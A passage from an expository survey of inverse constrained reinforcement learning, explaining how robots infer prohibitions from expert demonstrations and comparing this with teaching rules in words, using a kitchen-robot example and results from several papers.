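The rug and the lamp have the same score because forbidding either one removes the same route. More trips along the detour multiply both likelihoods by the same number, so they stay equal. The robot could prefer the rug only if it already had a reason to before it started watching, such as knowing that owners worry more about rugs than lamps.

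### Knowing when to stop

In the fourth row of the table, forbidding a spot on the long way raises the likelihood again, from 423 to 619, although nobody has banned anything there. Removing any route the expert did not take shrinks the sum further, so if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, forbidding everything the expert did not do always gives the highest likelihood. A robot that learned this would copy the recorded trips and never go anywhere else.

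The learner therefore needs a preference for few constraints. It could choose from a short list of plausible ones or penalize each one it adds, but checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Scobee and Sastry instead add constraints one at a time. Each candidate is a single state, action or feature, such as "on a rug". The algorithm forbids the candidate that appears in the largest share of expected trajectories but in none of the demonstrations. It then recalculates the expected trajectories under the new constraint and looks for the next candidate. This greedy procedure can miss the best combination, but the trajectories it removes always have at least 63% of the total probability of those the best set of the same size would remove.

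The robot stops adding constraints when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. Scobee and Sastry measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the routes in exactly the proportions the expert took them. They don't use the likelihood because its size depends on the number of demonstrations. In the kitchen, the divergence starts at 2.14, falls to 0.13 once the short route is ruled out, and reaches zero if the long way is ruled out too. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments, the robot would also forbid a spot on the long way, because the gain is 0.13, but with a threshold of 0.2 it would stop after forbidding the rug or the lamp.

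The extra ban has some justification. If only the short route were forbidden, an expert who behaved as the formula assumes would take the long way about 12% of the time. Three trips that all avoid the long way would be unremarkable, but thirty would have a probability of only about 2%. After thirty such trips, either something on the long way is also forbidden or the expert is more efficient than the robot assumed, and the trips alone are not enough to tell which.

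Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9 by 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden squares. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and an agent would rarely have moved that way even without the ban. With few demonstrations and a low threshold, it fitted the demonstrations closely by adding constraints that did not exist.

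The researchers also tested the algorithm on sixteen volunteers, who walked to a fixed goal around an obstacle. They divided the floor into cells one foot square. They had already learned the reward from recordings of people walking through the same space when it was empty, so they did not have to guess it. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three clear ones. The cells it correctly marked made the missed ones unlikely to be visited. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but risked more false marks. Because the obstacle was solid, the experiment tests the inference on real human movement but not on a rule that people could have broken.

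### Neural networks instead of lists

The greedy algorithm has to go through every state and action and needs to know exactly how the environment responds. A walking robot's states and actions can't all be listed, because its joint angles and speeds vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a neural network that gives each combination of state and action a number ζ between 0 and 1, where numbers near 1 mean "permitted". The paper's title has since become the name of a family of methods.

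A cartoon of two bridges illustrates the idea. An agent practises in a simulator where the lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal. In the real world, a lion is sitting on that bridge. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. An agent that notices the expert giving up reward can therefore learn to avoid the lower bridge without learning about the lion.

Training alternates between two steps. The agent first practises in the simulator until it earns as much reward as it can within the current constraint. The network then compares the agent's trajectories with the expert's, and adjusts its parameters θ to increase

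$$\operatorname{mean}\big[\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]-\operatorname{mean}\big[\log\zeta_\theta(\hat\tau)\big],$$

where the τ are the expert's trajectories, the τ̂ are the agent's, and ζ for a whole trajectory is the product of its values at each step. The first part makes what the expert did look more permitted, and the second makes what the agent did look less permitted. Where the two behave alike, the parts cancel. Liu and colleagues show the effect on a grid. The agent first heads straight for the goal, and the learner forbids the part of the path that the expert never used. The agent then finds another short cut and loses that one too, until its path matches the expert's. To keep the network from forbidding too much, Anwar and colleagues add a term that rewards values of ζ close to 1.

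In one test, an agent was supposed to drive clockwise around a track and earned 3 points each time it drove onto a golden tile. Without a constraint, it moved back and forth on one tile and earned more than the expert, who drove around the track. After learning from the expert's laps, the agent drove around the track too. In two other tasks, simulated walking robots learned to stay out of a region behind them, although walking backwards was easier than walking forwards. In all three tasks, the method matched the expert's reward and followed the expert's rules, but so did a baseline adapted from imitation learning. A plain classifier, trained to tell the expert's behaviour from that of an unconstrained agent, did much worse.

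The classifier may be better than its reward suggested. *Learning General Continuous Constraint from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Peng and Billard, 2024) reran one of the walking tasks with the original code and compared the learned forbidden regions directly with the true one. The classifier's region was about as accurate as the more elaborate method's. The classifier had earned less reward because it gave ζ a value of 0.5 wherever agent and expert overlapped, so even correct behaviour counted as a slight violation and the training program kept raising the penalty. When Peng and Billard counted only values below 0.2 as forbidden, the difference in reward disappeared. An agent can therefore behave badly with a good constraint if its own training goes wrong, and tests that score only behaviour can make the constraint look like the problem.

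### Working out which step was the violation

A trajectory that earns more than the expert's has probably broken a rule somewhere, but most of its steps may be allowed. The robot's hypothetical short route from the door to the sink starts and ends with the same steps as the expert's, so it would be wrong to forbid the floor in front of the sink. Peng and Billard address this with a technique for classification problems in which only one class has labels. For example, a doctor's records may list patients known to have a disease, while everyone else is a mixture of healthy people and undiagnosed cases.

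Here the states in the demonstrations are labelled as permitted, since the expert was there, and the states in the agent's higher-earning trajectories have no labels. Peng and Billard assume that every permitted state has the same chance f of carrying a label. Under that assumption, for any state s,

$$P(\text{permitted}\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{labelled}\mid s)}{f}.$$

An ordinary classifier can learn the probability on the right-hand side by distinguishing the expert's states from the agent's. To test whether a state is permitted, the researchers only have to lower the classifier's cut-off from 0.5 to half of f. With f at 0.4, the cut-off is 0.2. The floor in front of the sink might score 0.4, because both the agent and the expert go there, so it counts as permitted. The rug scores close to zero because only the agent goes there. The lamp and any bare floorboard on the short route also score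 close to zero, since the assumption requires the expert and agent to behave alike everywhere except in the forbidden places.

A badly trained agent produces poor trajectories for reasons unrelated to the constraint, so the method discards those with much lower reward than the expert's. The network can also forget constraints it learned earlier. Suppose there are two forbidden areas and the agent enters the left one first. The network learns to forbid that area and the agent moves away, so later rounds provide no more data about it, and the network may start classifying it as permitted again. To prevent this, Peng and Billard store the states that the network classifies with most confidence and keep training on them. In Scobee and Sastry's method, by contrast, a constraint stays on the list permanently once the algorithm has added it.

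They tested this with 20 demonstrations on each of two tasks. In one, a simulated robot earned reward for running round a wide circle but had to stay between two walls that cut across it. In the other, it had to get round a rectangular obstacle. Averaged over five runs, the learned regions matched the true ones more closely than those learned by Anwar and colleagues' method, and the agents broke the rules less often. However, the researchers chose the cut-off by hand, at 0.2 for the first task and 0.05 for the second, which amounts to giving the learner a rough size for the forbidden region. Peng and Billard's *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) describes a revised version that first uses a distance measure to pick out unlabelled states that are reliably forbidden, then trains the classifier on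 those states and the demonstrations. Peng and Billard report that this version does not mistakenly forbid states the expert visited, as earlier methods could.

### Accidents and occasional violations

Scobee and Sastry's formula gives the probability of a whole trajectory as though the expert chose all of it. On a slippery floor that is wrong, because the expert chooses where to step but not whether to slide. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, replace it with a version that models each choice using only what the expert knew at the time. They also change what a constraint means. Instead of banning a state outright, which may be impossible when anyone can slip, they limit the risk of ending up in it:

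$$P(s_{t+1}=x\mid s_t,a_t)\le\psi(x).$$

If ψ(x) is 0, the expert may take no chance of entering state x, and if it is 1, there is no restriction. The learner picks the lowest value consistent with the demonstrations, because lower values raise the likelihood for the same reason that forbidding more routes does. If the expert once took a step with a 10% chance of landing on the rug, the limit for the rug cannot be below 10%.

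McPherson and colleagues tried this on a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random other direction. The algorithm inferred constraints from 100 simulated demonstrations. The first few it chose sharply raised the likelihood of those demonstrations, and the fifth was still correct. The sixth was wrong and lay at the edge of the area the expert had visited. Some true constraints lay beyond that area, where the demonstrations gave no information. The researchers fixed the permitted risk at 0.25 for every square, so the experiment tested whether the algorithm could find the constrained squares, not whether it could learn how much risk the expert would accept.

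An expert may also break a rule occasionally without any bad luck. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single step on the rug in a hundred trips would permanently rule out the rug as a possible prohibition. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) instead learn soft constraints in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*. Their example is a rule to use no more than 3 units of energy on average, which lets the expert use 4 units on some trips if it uses 2 on others.

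Their method also alternates between an agent and a constraint. The agent finds the policy with the highest reward whose average cost stays within the limit. The learner then changes the cost function to maximise the cost of the policies found so far, while keeping the expert's average cost within the limit. Each round pushes the agent's latest policy over the limit, until the only high-reward policy left within it behaves like the expert. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version works, provided no other policy earns the same reward as the expert's. The practical version is simpler and lacks this guarantee. It also gives less weight to agent trajectories that look like the expert's, because otherwise the learner would raise and lower the cost of the same behaviour at once.

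In two small grids and two tasks where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the learned cost differed from the true cost by an average squared error of 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method. The researchers also used recordings of real highway traffic to learn what gap drivers keep at each speed. Nobody knows the true rule there, so they could only check whether the learned cost was low in the situations real drivers had been in. It was lower than with the other methods. A correct cost function must be low in those situations, but one that permitted everything would be too.

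### One prohibition, several tasks

None of these changes helps the robot tell the rug from the lamp, so it has to watch the expert do a different errand. Suppose the expert also walks past the lamp to fetch a book from a shelf. A ban on the lamp would have made that trip impossible, so the likelihood of a lamp ban drops to zero and the rug is the only candidate left. This works as long as the owner's rules stay the same between errands, which is part of what makes a rule a prohibition.

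Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, build a method on this idea. A kitchen robot should not break plates, they point out, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They describe the learning process as a game between two players whose interests are directly opposed. For each task k, the policy player looks for the policy π_k that earns the most reward without breaking the current constraint. The constraint player then replaces the constraint with the one that makes the policy player look worst compared with the expert. Leaving out a term that keeps its choices from swinging too wildly, it looks for

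$$\max_{c}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_k,c)-J(\pi_E^{k},c)\Big],$$

where J(π, c) is the total cost that policy π can expect to incur under the cost function c, and the policies with the subscript E are the expert's. With only one task, the constraint player gains by putting a cost on everything the expert did not visit. With several, it loses whenever it puts a cost on something the expert used in another task.

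Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze. A simulated four-legged robot had to get from one of two starting points on the left to one of the cells in the rightmost column, for ten tasks in all. It could walk through the walls, but every step inside one incurred a penalty under the hidden constraint. When the learner saw demonstrations of a single task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. The researchers then trained ten learners on one task each and combined their maps by averaging them or by keeping the highest value for each cell, but neither method gave a reasonable map. One learner trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls.

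An agent could infer a prohibition without seeing every possible task. Kim and colleagues prove that if an agent learns the constraint from enough tasks and is then trained under it, it will on average do about as well as the expert on new tasks from the same source, in both reward and safety. They also show that learning the constraint exactly would take about as many suitable expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and they regard this as the wrong goal. A robot that will never have a reason to climb on the refrigerator does not need to know whether climbing on it is allowed.

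The method also recovered a speed limit and a forbidden region almost exactly in two single-goal tasks, but these results relied on specifying in advance that the first constraint involved only speed and the second only position, and that each had a straight-line boundary.

### Learning without anyone breaking the rule

Most of these methods learn by letting an agent try the tempting behaviour. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would have to drive over the rug several thousand times to learn that it should not. The method that Zhang and colleagues described in October 2026 avoids this by learning the constraint from the expert's recordings alone. It first trains a network on the recordings to predict how the robot moves, then extracts two kinds of evidence.

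The first comes from the expert's own path. If the expert is doing as well as the rules allow, then wherever a small change would have earned more reward, a constraint must have prevented it. Mathematicians express this with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. In a simplified form that ignores the terms for the robot's movement, they are

$$\nabla r=\lambda\,\nabla c,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,c=0.$$

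In this version, c is negative where the expert may go, positive where it may not, and zero on the boundary. Either λ is zero and no small change would increase the reward, or c is zero and the expert is at the boundary and could increase the reward only by crossing it. For example, a driver who is late for work but holds a steady 50 km/h is probably at a speed limit.

The second kind of evidence comes from behaviour the expert avoided. The method takes 24 steps from a demonstration, randomly alters the expert's actions in 64 ways, and uses the learned model to predict where each version would lead. It keeps the versions that would have earned more reward than the expert did, and trains the constraint network to treat them as forbidden. The comparison includes an estimate of the reward still to come after the 24 steps, since a change could bring high reward at first but leave the robot stuck.

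Zhang and colleagues prove that this selection would be correct if the expert were the best possible and the predictions were exact. Suppose some altered version earned more without breaking any rule. The expert could have followed that version, carried on from there and done better, which contradicts the assumption that the expert was the best. So any altered version that earns more must break a rule at some point. This is the same argument as in the kitchen example, applied to thousands of small detours that nobody has to carry out.

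The conditions do not hold exactly in practice, so the researchers checked the selected versions against the true constraints in five simulated walking tasks. In every task, at least 92% of the selected versions violated them, and in three tasks all of them did. The violation often came late. In a task where the robot had to stay on one side of a line, none of the selected versions had crossed it after one step, but 83% were across it at the end.

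In four mazes, the overlap between the learned forbidden area and the true one averaged 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also used recordings of possible violations. In the walking tasks, agents trained with the new constraint broke the rule 35% to 97% less often than those trained with ICSDICE's constraint, depending on the task. The largest drop was from 88 to 3 violating steps per 1,000. The experiments show that a learner can find the rule without unsafe data, but they don't show that the whole process can do without it, because the agents were still trained on the recordings of possible violations, after the steps that the learned constraint marked as forbidden had been removed.

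When the researchers gave the learner the form of the rule and it had to find only one number, a single demonstration was sometimes enough to find it. In one task, the true boundary was −3 and the method estimated −2.98. In another task with the same true boundary, the demonstrations fitted the optimality conditions less well and the estimate was −2.05.

### What the learner must already know

All these methods rely on a known nominal reward. If the expert in the kitchen likes the feel of the mat, that preference explains the detour without a prohibition. Some methods infer the reward and the constraint together, but Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested a learner that had only an approximate reward, learned from examples. In one walking task, violations rose from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. They fell to 67 when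 the researchers also trained the approximation to change in the same directions as the true reward, but this requires knowing the true reward. Kim and colleagues mention a method by David Lindner and others that needs no reward. It treats everything outside the demonstrations as unsafe and lets the agent do only mixtures of what the experts did, so the agent may perform very badly on a new task.

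The expert also has to be reasonably good at the task. If the expert took the detour out of habit, a learner that assumes efficiency will infer a prohibition that does not exist, and Gaurav and colleagues expect their own method to make this mistake. The maximum entropy formula allows for some random inefficiency, but not a consistent habit. For a single task, however, Kim and colleagues guarantee that the agent will be about as safe as the expert and earn at least as much reward, even if the expert is not optimal. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer recovered the true constraint exactly, but the agent was as safe as the expert and earned more.

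Finally, the learner has to know which alternatives were open to the expert, which requires a model of how the environment works. Scobee and Sastry give the learner a complete model, as do McPherson and colleagues. The neural methods of Anwar and colleagues, Gaurav and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Peng and Billard let the agent practise in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues' method learns a model from the demonstrations, but that model is least reliable away from the expert's path, where the alternatives are. The model also affects what the learner forbids. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm rules out any action that leads to a state with no permitted way out, because a sensible expert would avoid that state too. A heavy robot that cannot stop quickly therefore has to avoid some of the bare floor in front of the rug, and a lighter robot that learned from the heavy robot's demonstrations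 might avoid the same floor unnecessarily.

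## How much teaching each method needs

A learner is sample-efficient if it needs few examples to reach a given standard. For prohibitions, a workable standard is moving from even odds that something is forbidden to odds of 100 to 1. One sentence from a trusted owner is enough if the robot understands it. Reaching the same standard by demonstration can take anywhere from two to many thousands of demonstrations.

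The number of examples leaves out much of the effort, data and training involved, though. The teacher spends some effort on each prohibition, whether typing a line or walking to the sink. The learner needs data for each prohibition, and with demonstrations that often includes a lot of practice in a simulator. The learner also needs earlier training to understand words. The evidence on these requirements comes from a calculation on the kitchen example, from work on demonstrations alone, and from experiments in which people or neural networks taught each other which objects were worth choosing. None of those experiments taught a machine the same prohibition both in words and through demonstrations.

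### Demonstrations work where breaking the rule is tempting

After three trips along the detour, the kitchen robot already puts the odds that something on the short route is forbidden at more than 100 to 1, because each trip multiplies those odds by about 7.5 in Scobee and Sastry's calculation.

Suppose instead that the owner allows the short route but forbids a spot on the long one, because the cat sleeps there. The expert now usually takes the short route. Even without the rule, an expert would have taken the long route on only 1.6% of trips, so each trip that avoids the cat is weak evidence that the rule exists. It multiplies the odds of the rule by 1.016, and the robot needs 288 such trips to reach odds of 100 to 1. In words, "keep away from the cat's bed" is as easy to say as "keep off the rug".

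The general relationship is simple. Let q be the chance that an expert who had never heard of the prohibition would break it on one trip. Each trip that complies then multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − q), so the number of trips N has to satisfy

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 100}{-\ln(1-q)}\;\approx\;\frac{4.6}{q}\quad\text{when } q \text{ is small.}$$

| Chance of breaking the rule on one trip if it did not exist | Demonstrations needed for odds of 100 to 1 |
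|---|---|
| 87% (short route) | 3 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1.6% (long way round) | 288 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

The number of trips needed also depends on what the robot already knows. If it knows that the short route is ruled out, the chance of taking the long way rises to about 12%, and 37 trips are enough to learn about the cat.

The difference is larger when the expert is more careful. If all the travel penalties were doubled, two trips would be enough to reveal a rule against the short route, but it would take about 14,000 to reveal one against the long way. A perfect expert never goes the long way, whether or not there is a rule, so no number of trips would reveal a rule against it.

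Rules about emergencies are hard to teach through demonstrations. One sentence can tell a learner never to pour water on burning oil, but thousands of recorded meals would provide almost no evidence of that rule, because oil almost never catches fire in ordinary cooking.

Which demonstrations the learner gets matters as much as how many. Chou and colleagues used a grid of 25 squares with a hidden U-shaped forbidden area. Any combination of squares might have been forbidden, which gives more than 33 million possibilities. The expert took the shortest permitted path between various starting points and goals. The learner used these paths, and the shorter ones the expert had not taken, to narrow the possibilities to 11,648 after one demonstration, 48 after two, 12 after three and 3 after four. When it used only the squares the expert had visited, it still had 256 left after four.

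A fifth demonstration would not have removed the doubt about the two remaining squares, because no errand on that grid has a shorter path that runs through just one of them.

Chou and colleagues also prove that, more generally, demonstrations can establish with certainty only the outer edge of a forbidden area, to the depth of one of the machine's steps. Any shortcut through the middle has to cross the edge first, so a ban on the edge alone is enough to explain why the expert stayed away. The learner can infer that the middle is also forbidden by assuming that forbidden areas are solid, but the demonstrations don't supply that assumption. A stated rule such as "Keep out of the pond" already covers the middle.

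More of the same demonstrations may also achieve little in practice. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained robot control models on 8,000 demonstrations of household tasks, 40 for each of 200 tasks. They kept only recordings in which the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule. Among runs in which the robot engaged with the task, the share with a violation fell from 54% to 21% for the model π0.5. But across the trained models the rate was still between 21% and 42%, and adding more of the same demonstrations did not eliminate the remaining violations. These models copy actions rather than infer constraints, and their instructions apparently mentioned the safety requirement as well, so the result doesn't measure constraint inference. It does suggest that adding more good demonstrations doesn't make up for a lack of informative ones.

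### Getting more out of each demonstration

*Showing Versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) introduces a model of deliberate teaching with the example of a cook preparing chicken. The cook would ordinarily just wash their hands and continue, but when teaching a beginner they may wash them slowly and in full view, so that the beginner notices that raw chicken must not touch the other food. The paper is about learning rewards, but one of its experiments comes close to teaching prohibitions.

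In the model, the teacher imagines an observer who assumes that the teacher is simply doing the task. The teacher then favours behaviour that would lead this observer to the right conclusion:

$$P_{\text{show}}(\xi\mid R)\;\propto\;P_{\text{observer}}(R\mid\xi)^{\alpha}.$$

Here ξ is a trajectory, R is the reward function the teacher wants to convey, and a larger α means the teacher chooses more strictly. Teaching the even numbers with examples works the same way. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both contain only even numbers, but someone who saw the first would probably think the lesson was about the number 2.

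Ho and colleagues compared playing with teaching on a grid of white, orange, purple and cyan tiles. White tiles were always safe, and each of the other colours was either safe or lost the player two points. They told 58 people which colours were safe. Some then played for points, while others knew that a partner would watch their moves and have to apply the lesson to a different grid. The players took efficient routes, while the teachers walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. The teachers revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the players. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which was not designed to account for teaching, recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' routes than from the players'.

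So people show a ban largely by making a point of using everything that is allowed. The kitchen owner could walk past the lamp without needing to, then step carefully around the rug. One such trip would show that walking past the lamp is allowed.

Constraint inference depends on the expert being efficient, so a teacher who wanders can mislead the learner. A learner that treats every more efficient alternative as a violation would take the longer route as evidence that something blocked all the shorter paths. Teacher and learner therefore have to agree on whether the teacher is demonstrating the task or just doing it. Wandering also takes the teacher more time, though in this experiment the teachers won about as many points as the players.

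The learner can instead choose where a demonstration starts and ends, and leave the route to the expert. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) describe an algorithm that does this in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*. It begins with a few demonstrations and uses the same optimality conditions as Zhang and colleagues to find the moments when the expert was at the limit of an unknown constraint. From these moments it builds a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the constraint everywhere and gives the uncertainty of each estimate.

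The algorithm then draws several plausible versions of the constraint from this model. For each version, it finds the point on the boundary where the model is least certain and places a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted path should touch the boundary there. The right placement depends on whether the boundary bulges outwards or inwards at that point, which isn't yet known, so the algorithm requests one demonstration for each case. It adds the new demonstrations to its data and repeats the process.

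Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. The table gives the percentage of test points each method misclassified as permitted or forbidden, in simulations where a program produced the demonstrations.

| Machine and constraint | Chosen errands | Random errands |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first shape | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second shape | 0% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, third shape | 0.44% | 5.08% |
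| Quadcopter, hourglass shape | 0.81% | 5.77% |

The advantage was smaller for a simpler machine and a box-shaped obstacle, where the error rates were 2.4% and 3.1%. The researchers also ran the method on a real robot arm and report better results than with random errands, but they give no percentages.

The learner raises q in the calculation above by choosing the errands. If it asks the expert to walk from one side of the cat's bed to the other, the bed is in the way, and a few trips teach as much as 288 did before. But the expert then has to run errands that nobody needed. Some requests may also be impossible. In one setting, the algorithm will propose a starting point that its model rates as only 30% likely to be permitted, so a human expert might have to refuse, though the refusal would be informative. Choosing errands cannot help with the last two squares in Chou and colleagues' grid,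 because no errand can distinguish them.

A teacher also has to know when they have given enough demonstrations. Most methods don't let the user specify how confident the learner should be, so the user cannot tell whether ten demonstrations were enough. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user set a confidence level. The method then either returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one, or reports that it needs more demonstrations.

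### People teaching people

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) directly compared language with demonstration in *Show or tell?*. People taught other people concepts of good and bad objects, so the results apply to machines and prohibitions only by analogy.

In their online game, the learner steers a figure around a screen that has five objects in each corner. Every object is blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and these features determine whether it earns or loses a point. Only the teacher can see the values. The learner gets 30 seconds to study the screen and 8 seconds to collect objects, and then both players see the score. Some teachers then type messages, which the learner cannot answer, and others replay the level while the learner watches. After ten rounds, the learner has to give the value of each of the eight kinds of object.

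The first experiment had 416 participants in 208 pairs and used rules at three levels of complexity. The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as blue objects being good. The intermediate rules combined two features, so the good objects might be solid pink ones and hollow blue ones. The hardest rules needed all three features. Learners did worse as the rules became more complex, and the decline was steeper for those taught by demonstration. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the hardest.

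Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to learn a simpler rule than the real one. Someone who sees the teacher pick up mostly triangles may conclude that triangles are good and squares are bad, when the rule also depends on colour and fill. The overall effect was weak (p = .045). Language learners also simplified the hardest rules, but demonstration learners simplified even the intermediate ones. The teachers may have caused some of this, since it is reasonable to start by teaching a rough rule that earns points quickly.

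The researchers suspected that language did better because it let teachers refer to features like "pink" directly, whereas a demonstration can only involve particular objects. In a second experiment, with 568 participants in 284 pairs, they hid the colours, shapes and fills from half of the teachers, who could still see where each object was and whether it was good. This experiment used only the simple and intermediate rules.

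Hiding the objects' features hardly affected teaching by demonstration. Three quarters of all demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the level, which a teacher can do without knowing what the objects look like. Teaching by language got much worse, because teachers who could not see the features fell back on messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which described one screen and gave little information about the next. One teacher listed the value of every object in every round. These teachers typed more than the other language teachers, but their learners learned less. With intermediate rules, their learners ended up knowing about as little as those who had watched demonstrations. With simple rules, most eventually learned them, but their lower scores along the way show that they learned more slowly than the demonstration groups.

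So stating a prohibition takes little teaching only if the teacher can put what matters into words. The owner who bans the rug can do this, but the practised driver who keeps a safe gap on the highway may not be able to, like the teachers who could see which objects were good but not why.

Players also rated how difficult the game was. When teachers demonstrated intermediate rules, they found the game easy but learners found it hard. With language, the two agreed, and both found it easy as long as the teacher could see the features. Demonstration therefore takes the teacher little effort partly because it leaves most of the effort to the learner.

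A few features of the game limit the comparison. A bad object took away only one point, the same amount a good one added, whereas a real prohibition is supposed to hold whatever the gain. The learners could also learn from practising and seeing their scores, not only from the teaching. No teacher could collect everything in eight seconds, so an object left on the screen might have been bad or merely too far away. This ambiguity is common when learning from what someone did not do. Sumers and colleagues add that the balance may be different for physical skills, and that people teach music, dance, cooking and sport by demonstration even though these fields have large vocabularies.

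### How many examples one sentence replaces

In *How many observations is one generic worth?*, Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum tried to measure how many examples teach as much as one generic, which is a sentence about a whole category, such as "Birds fly". Participants played scientists on a new planet, where a colleague introduced them to a kind of bird called a fep. Some read that "Feps have white wings". Others saw between one and four feps with white wings, which the colleague either showed them deliberately or uncovered by accident. All participants then estimated the chance that the next fep would have white wings.

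The sentence produced more confidence than any single example. When the colleague also named the feature, it took about two deliberate examples or three accidental ones to match the sentence. When the colleague only pointed, it took about three deliberate examples, and even four accidental ones did not clearly match it.

Two or three is a much smaller advantage than the kitchen calculation gives for the cat's bed, and it is close to the figure for the short route. The advantage is smaller than for the cat's bed because every fep has a visible white wing, while a prohibition shows up only when somebody had a reason to break it. How many examples a statement is worth also depends on how broad the category is. Tessler and colleagues chose narrow categories, and point out that teaching that mammals are warm-blooded would take more examples and more varied ones, such as bears, cats and whales.

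### Agents that have to invent their own words

The people in these experiments had decades of practice in English, and the experiments did not count that practice as part of the teaching needed. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, removed this advantage by using pairs of neural networks that began with no shared language. Their experiment also dealt with rewards and concepts and included no prohibitions.

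In each game, every colour and every shape has a value, and a student network has to pick the most valuable of three objects. Only the teacher network is given the values, and it isn't shown which three objects the student will face. In the language version, the teacher sends ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, none of which has a meaning at the start. In the demonstration version, it sends two examples, each showing three objects with the teacher's choice marked. The two networks learn to communicate by training together for 128,000 games. The researchers then test them on new combinations of values.

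With three colours and three shapes, demonstration did better. There are only 36 ways to assign the values, and the language pairs had more or less memorised the ones they trained on. With four or more of each, language did better. Its performance stayed fairly level up to five colours and five shapes and dropped a little at six, while demonstration got steadily worse. The number of possible three-object examples grows from 84 with three colours and shapes to 7,140 with six, so any two examples cover less of what the student needs to know. The number of general facts like "red is good" grows much more slowly.

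Teaching by language also worked better when the teachers were poorly trained. When the teachers had seen only 5% of the possible assignments, students taught by demonstration did no better than chance, while those taught by language still did well above it. In the run the researchers examined, the language teacher used only two different messages. Each must have stood for something rough, such as which colours tended to be good, but that was still more useful than two badly chosen examples.

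Both experiments thus favour language for complicated rules. For easy rules, Sumers and colleagues found language at least as good as demonstration, while Yu and colleagues found demonstration better. The results probably differ because the human players already had the words. If a pair has to build a vocabulary first, doing so may not be worth the effort for a very simple lesson.

### The argument for language, and its hidden cost

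The argument that language is the more sample-efficient way to teach prohibitions rests on four premises:

1. A sentence can name what makes something forbidden, while a demonstration leaves the learner to work it out.
2. The less tempting the forbidden act and the more complicated the rule, the more demonstrations the learner needs, while the sentence grows by a few words at most.
3. The teacher can put the rule into words.
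4. The learner already understands those words.

If all four hold, the teacher has to supply less to state a prohibition than to demonstrate it. The second experiment by Sumers and colleagues supports the claim about naming well, since language lost its advantage once teachers could not refer to features. The claim about growing numbers of demonstrations follows from the likelihood calculation in the case of temptation, and experiments with people and with neural networks both support it for complicated rules. It is weakest for simple rules that the expert has a strong incentive to break, where a sentence saves two or three demonstrations and may save nothing if recordings of the expert already exist. Whether the teacher can state the rule varies from case to case.

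The main objection is to the assumption that the learner already understands the words. Learning them also takes data, and a count that starts when the owner states the prohibition leaves out most of it. HazardWorld's interpreter, for instance, needed about 5,000 practice episodes before it could interpret new sentences.

Whether this matters depends on how many prohibitions share the cost. Let T be the earlier training, m the number of prohibitions and N the number of demonstrations each would need. Counting a sentence as one example, language comes out ahead when

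$$T+m<mN,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad m>\frac{T}{N-1}.$$

With T at 5,000, the owner would have to teach more than 2,500 prohibitions like the one on the rug, at three demonstrations each, before language took less teaching than demonstrations. For prohibitions like the one on the cat's bed, at 288 demonstrations each, 18 would be enough. This estimate is rough. It overstates the teaching language needs by counting an episode of random wandering in a simulator the same as an expert's trip, which takes far more effort to produce. But it also leaves out the work of writing HazardWorld's sentences and the code that defined them.

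Demonstrations also need preparation. Inferring a constraint from them usually means alternating between training an agent and revising the constraint, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, and every new prohibition may need the cycle repeated. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that existing algorithms collect their practice data by interacting with an environment, and that how efficiently they do this was unknown. They propose two ways of choosing where to explore, with mathematical limits on how much data each one needs. A robot given only three demonstrations can therefore still need a lot of practice to learn from them.

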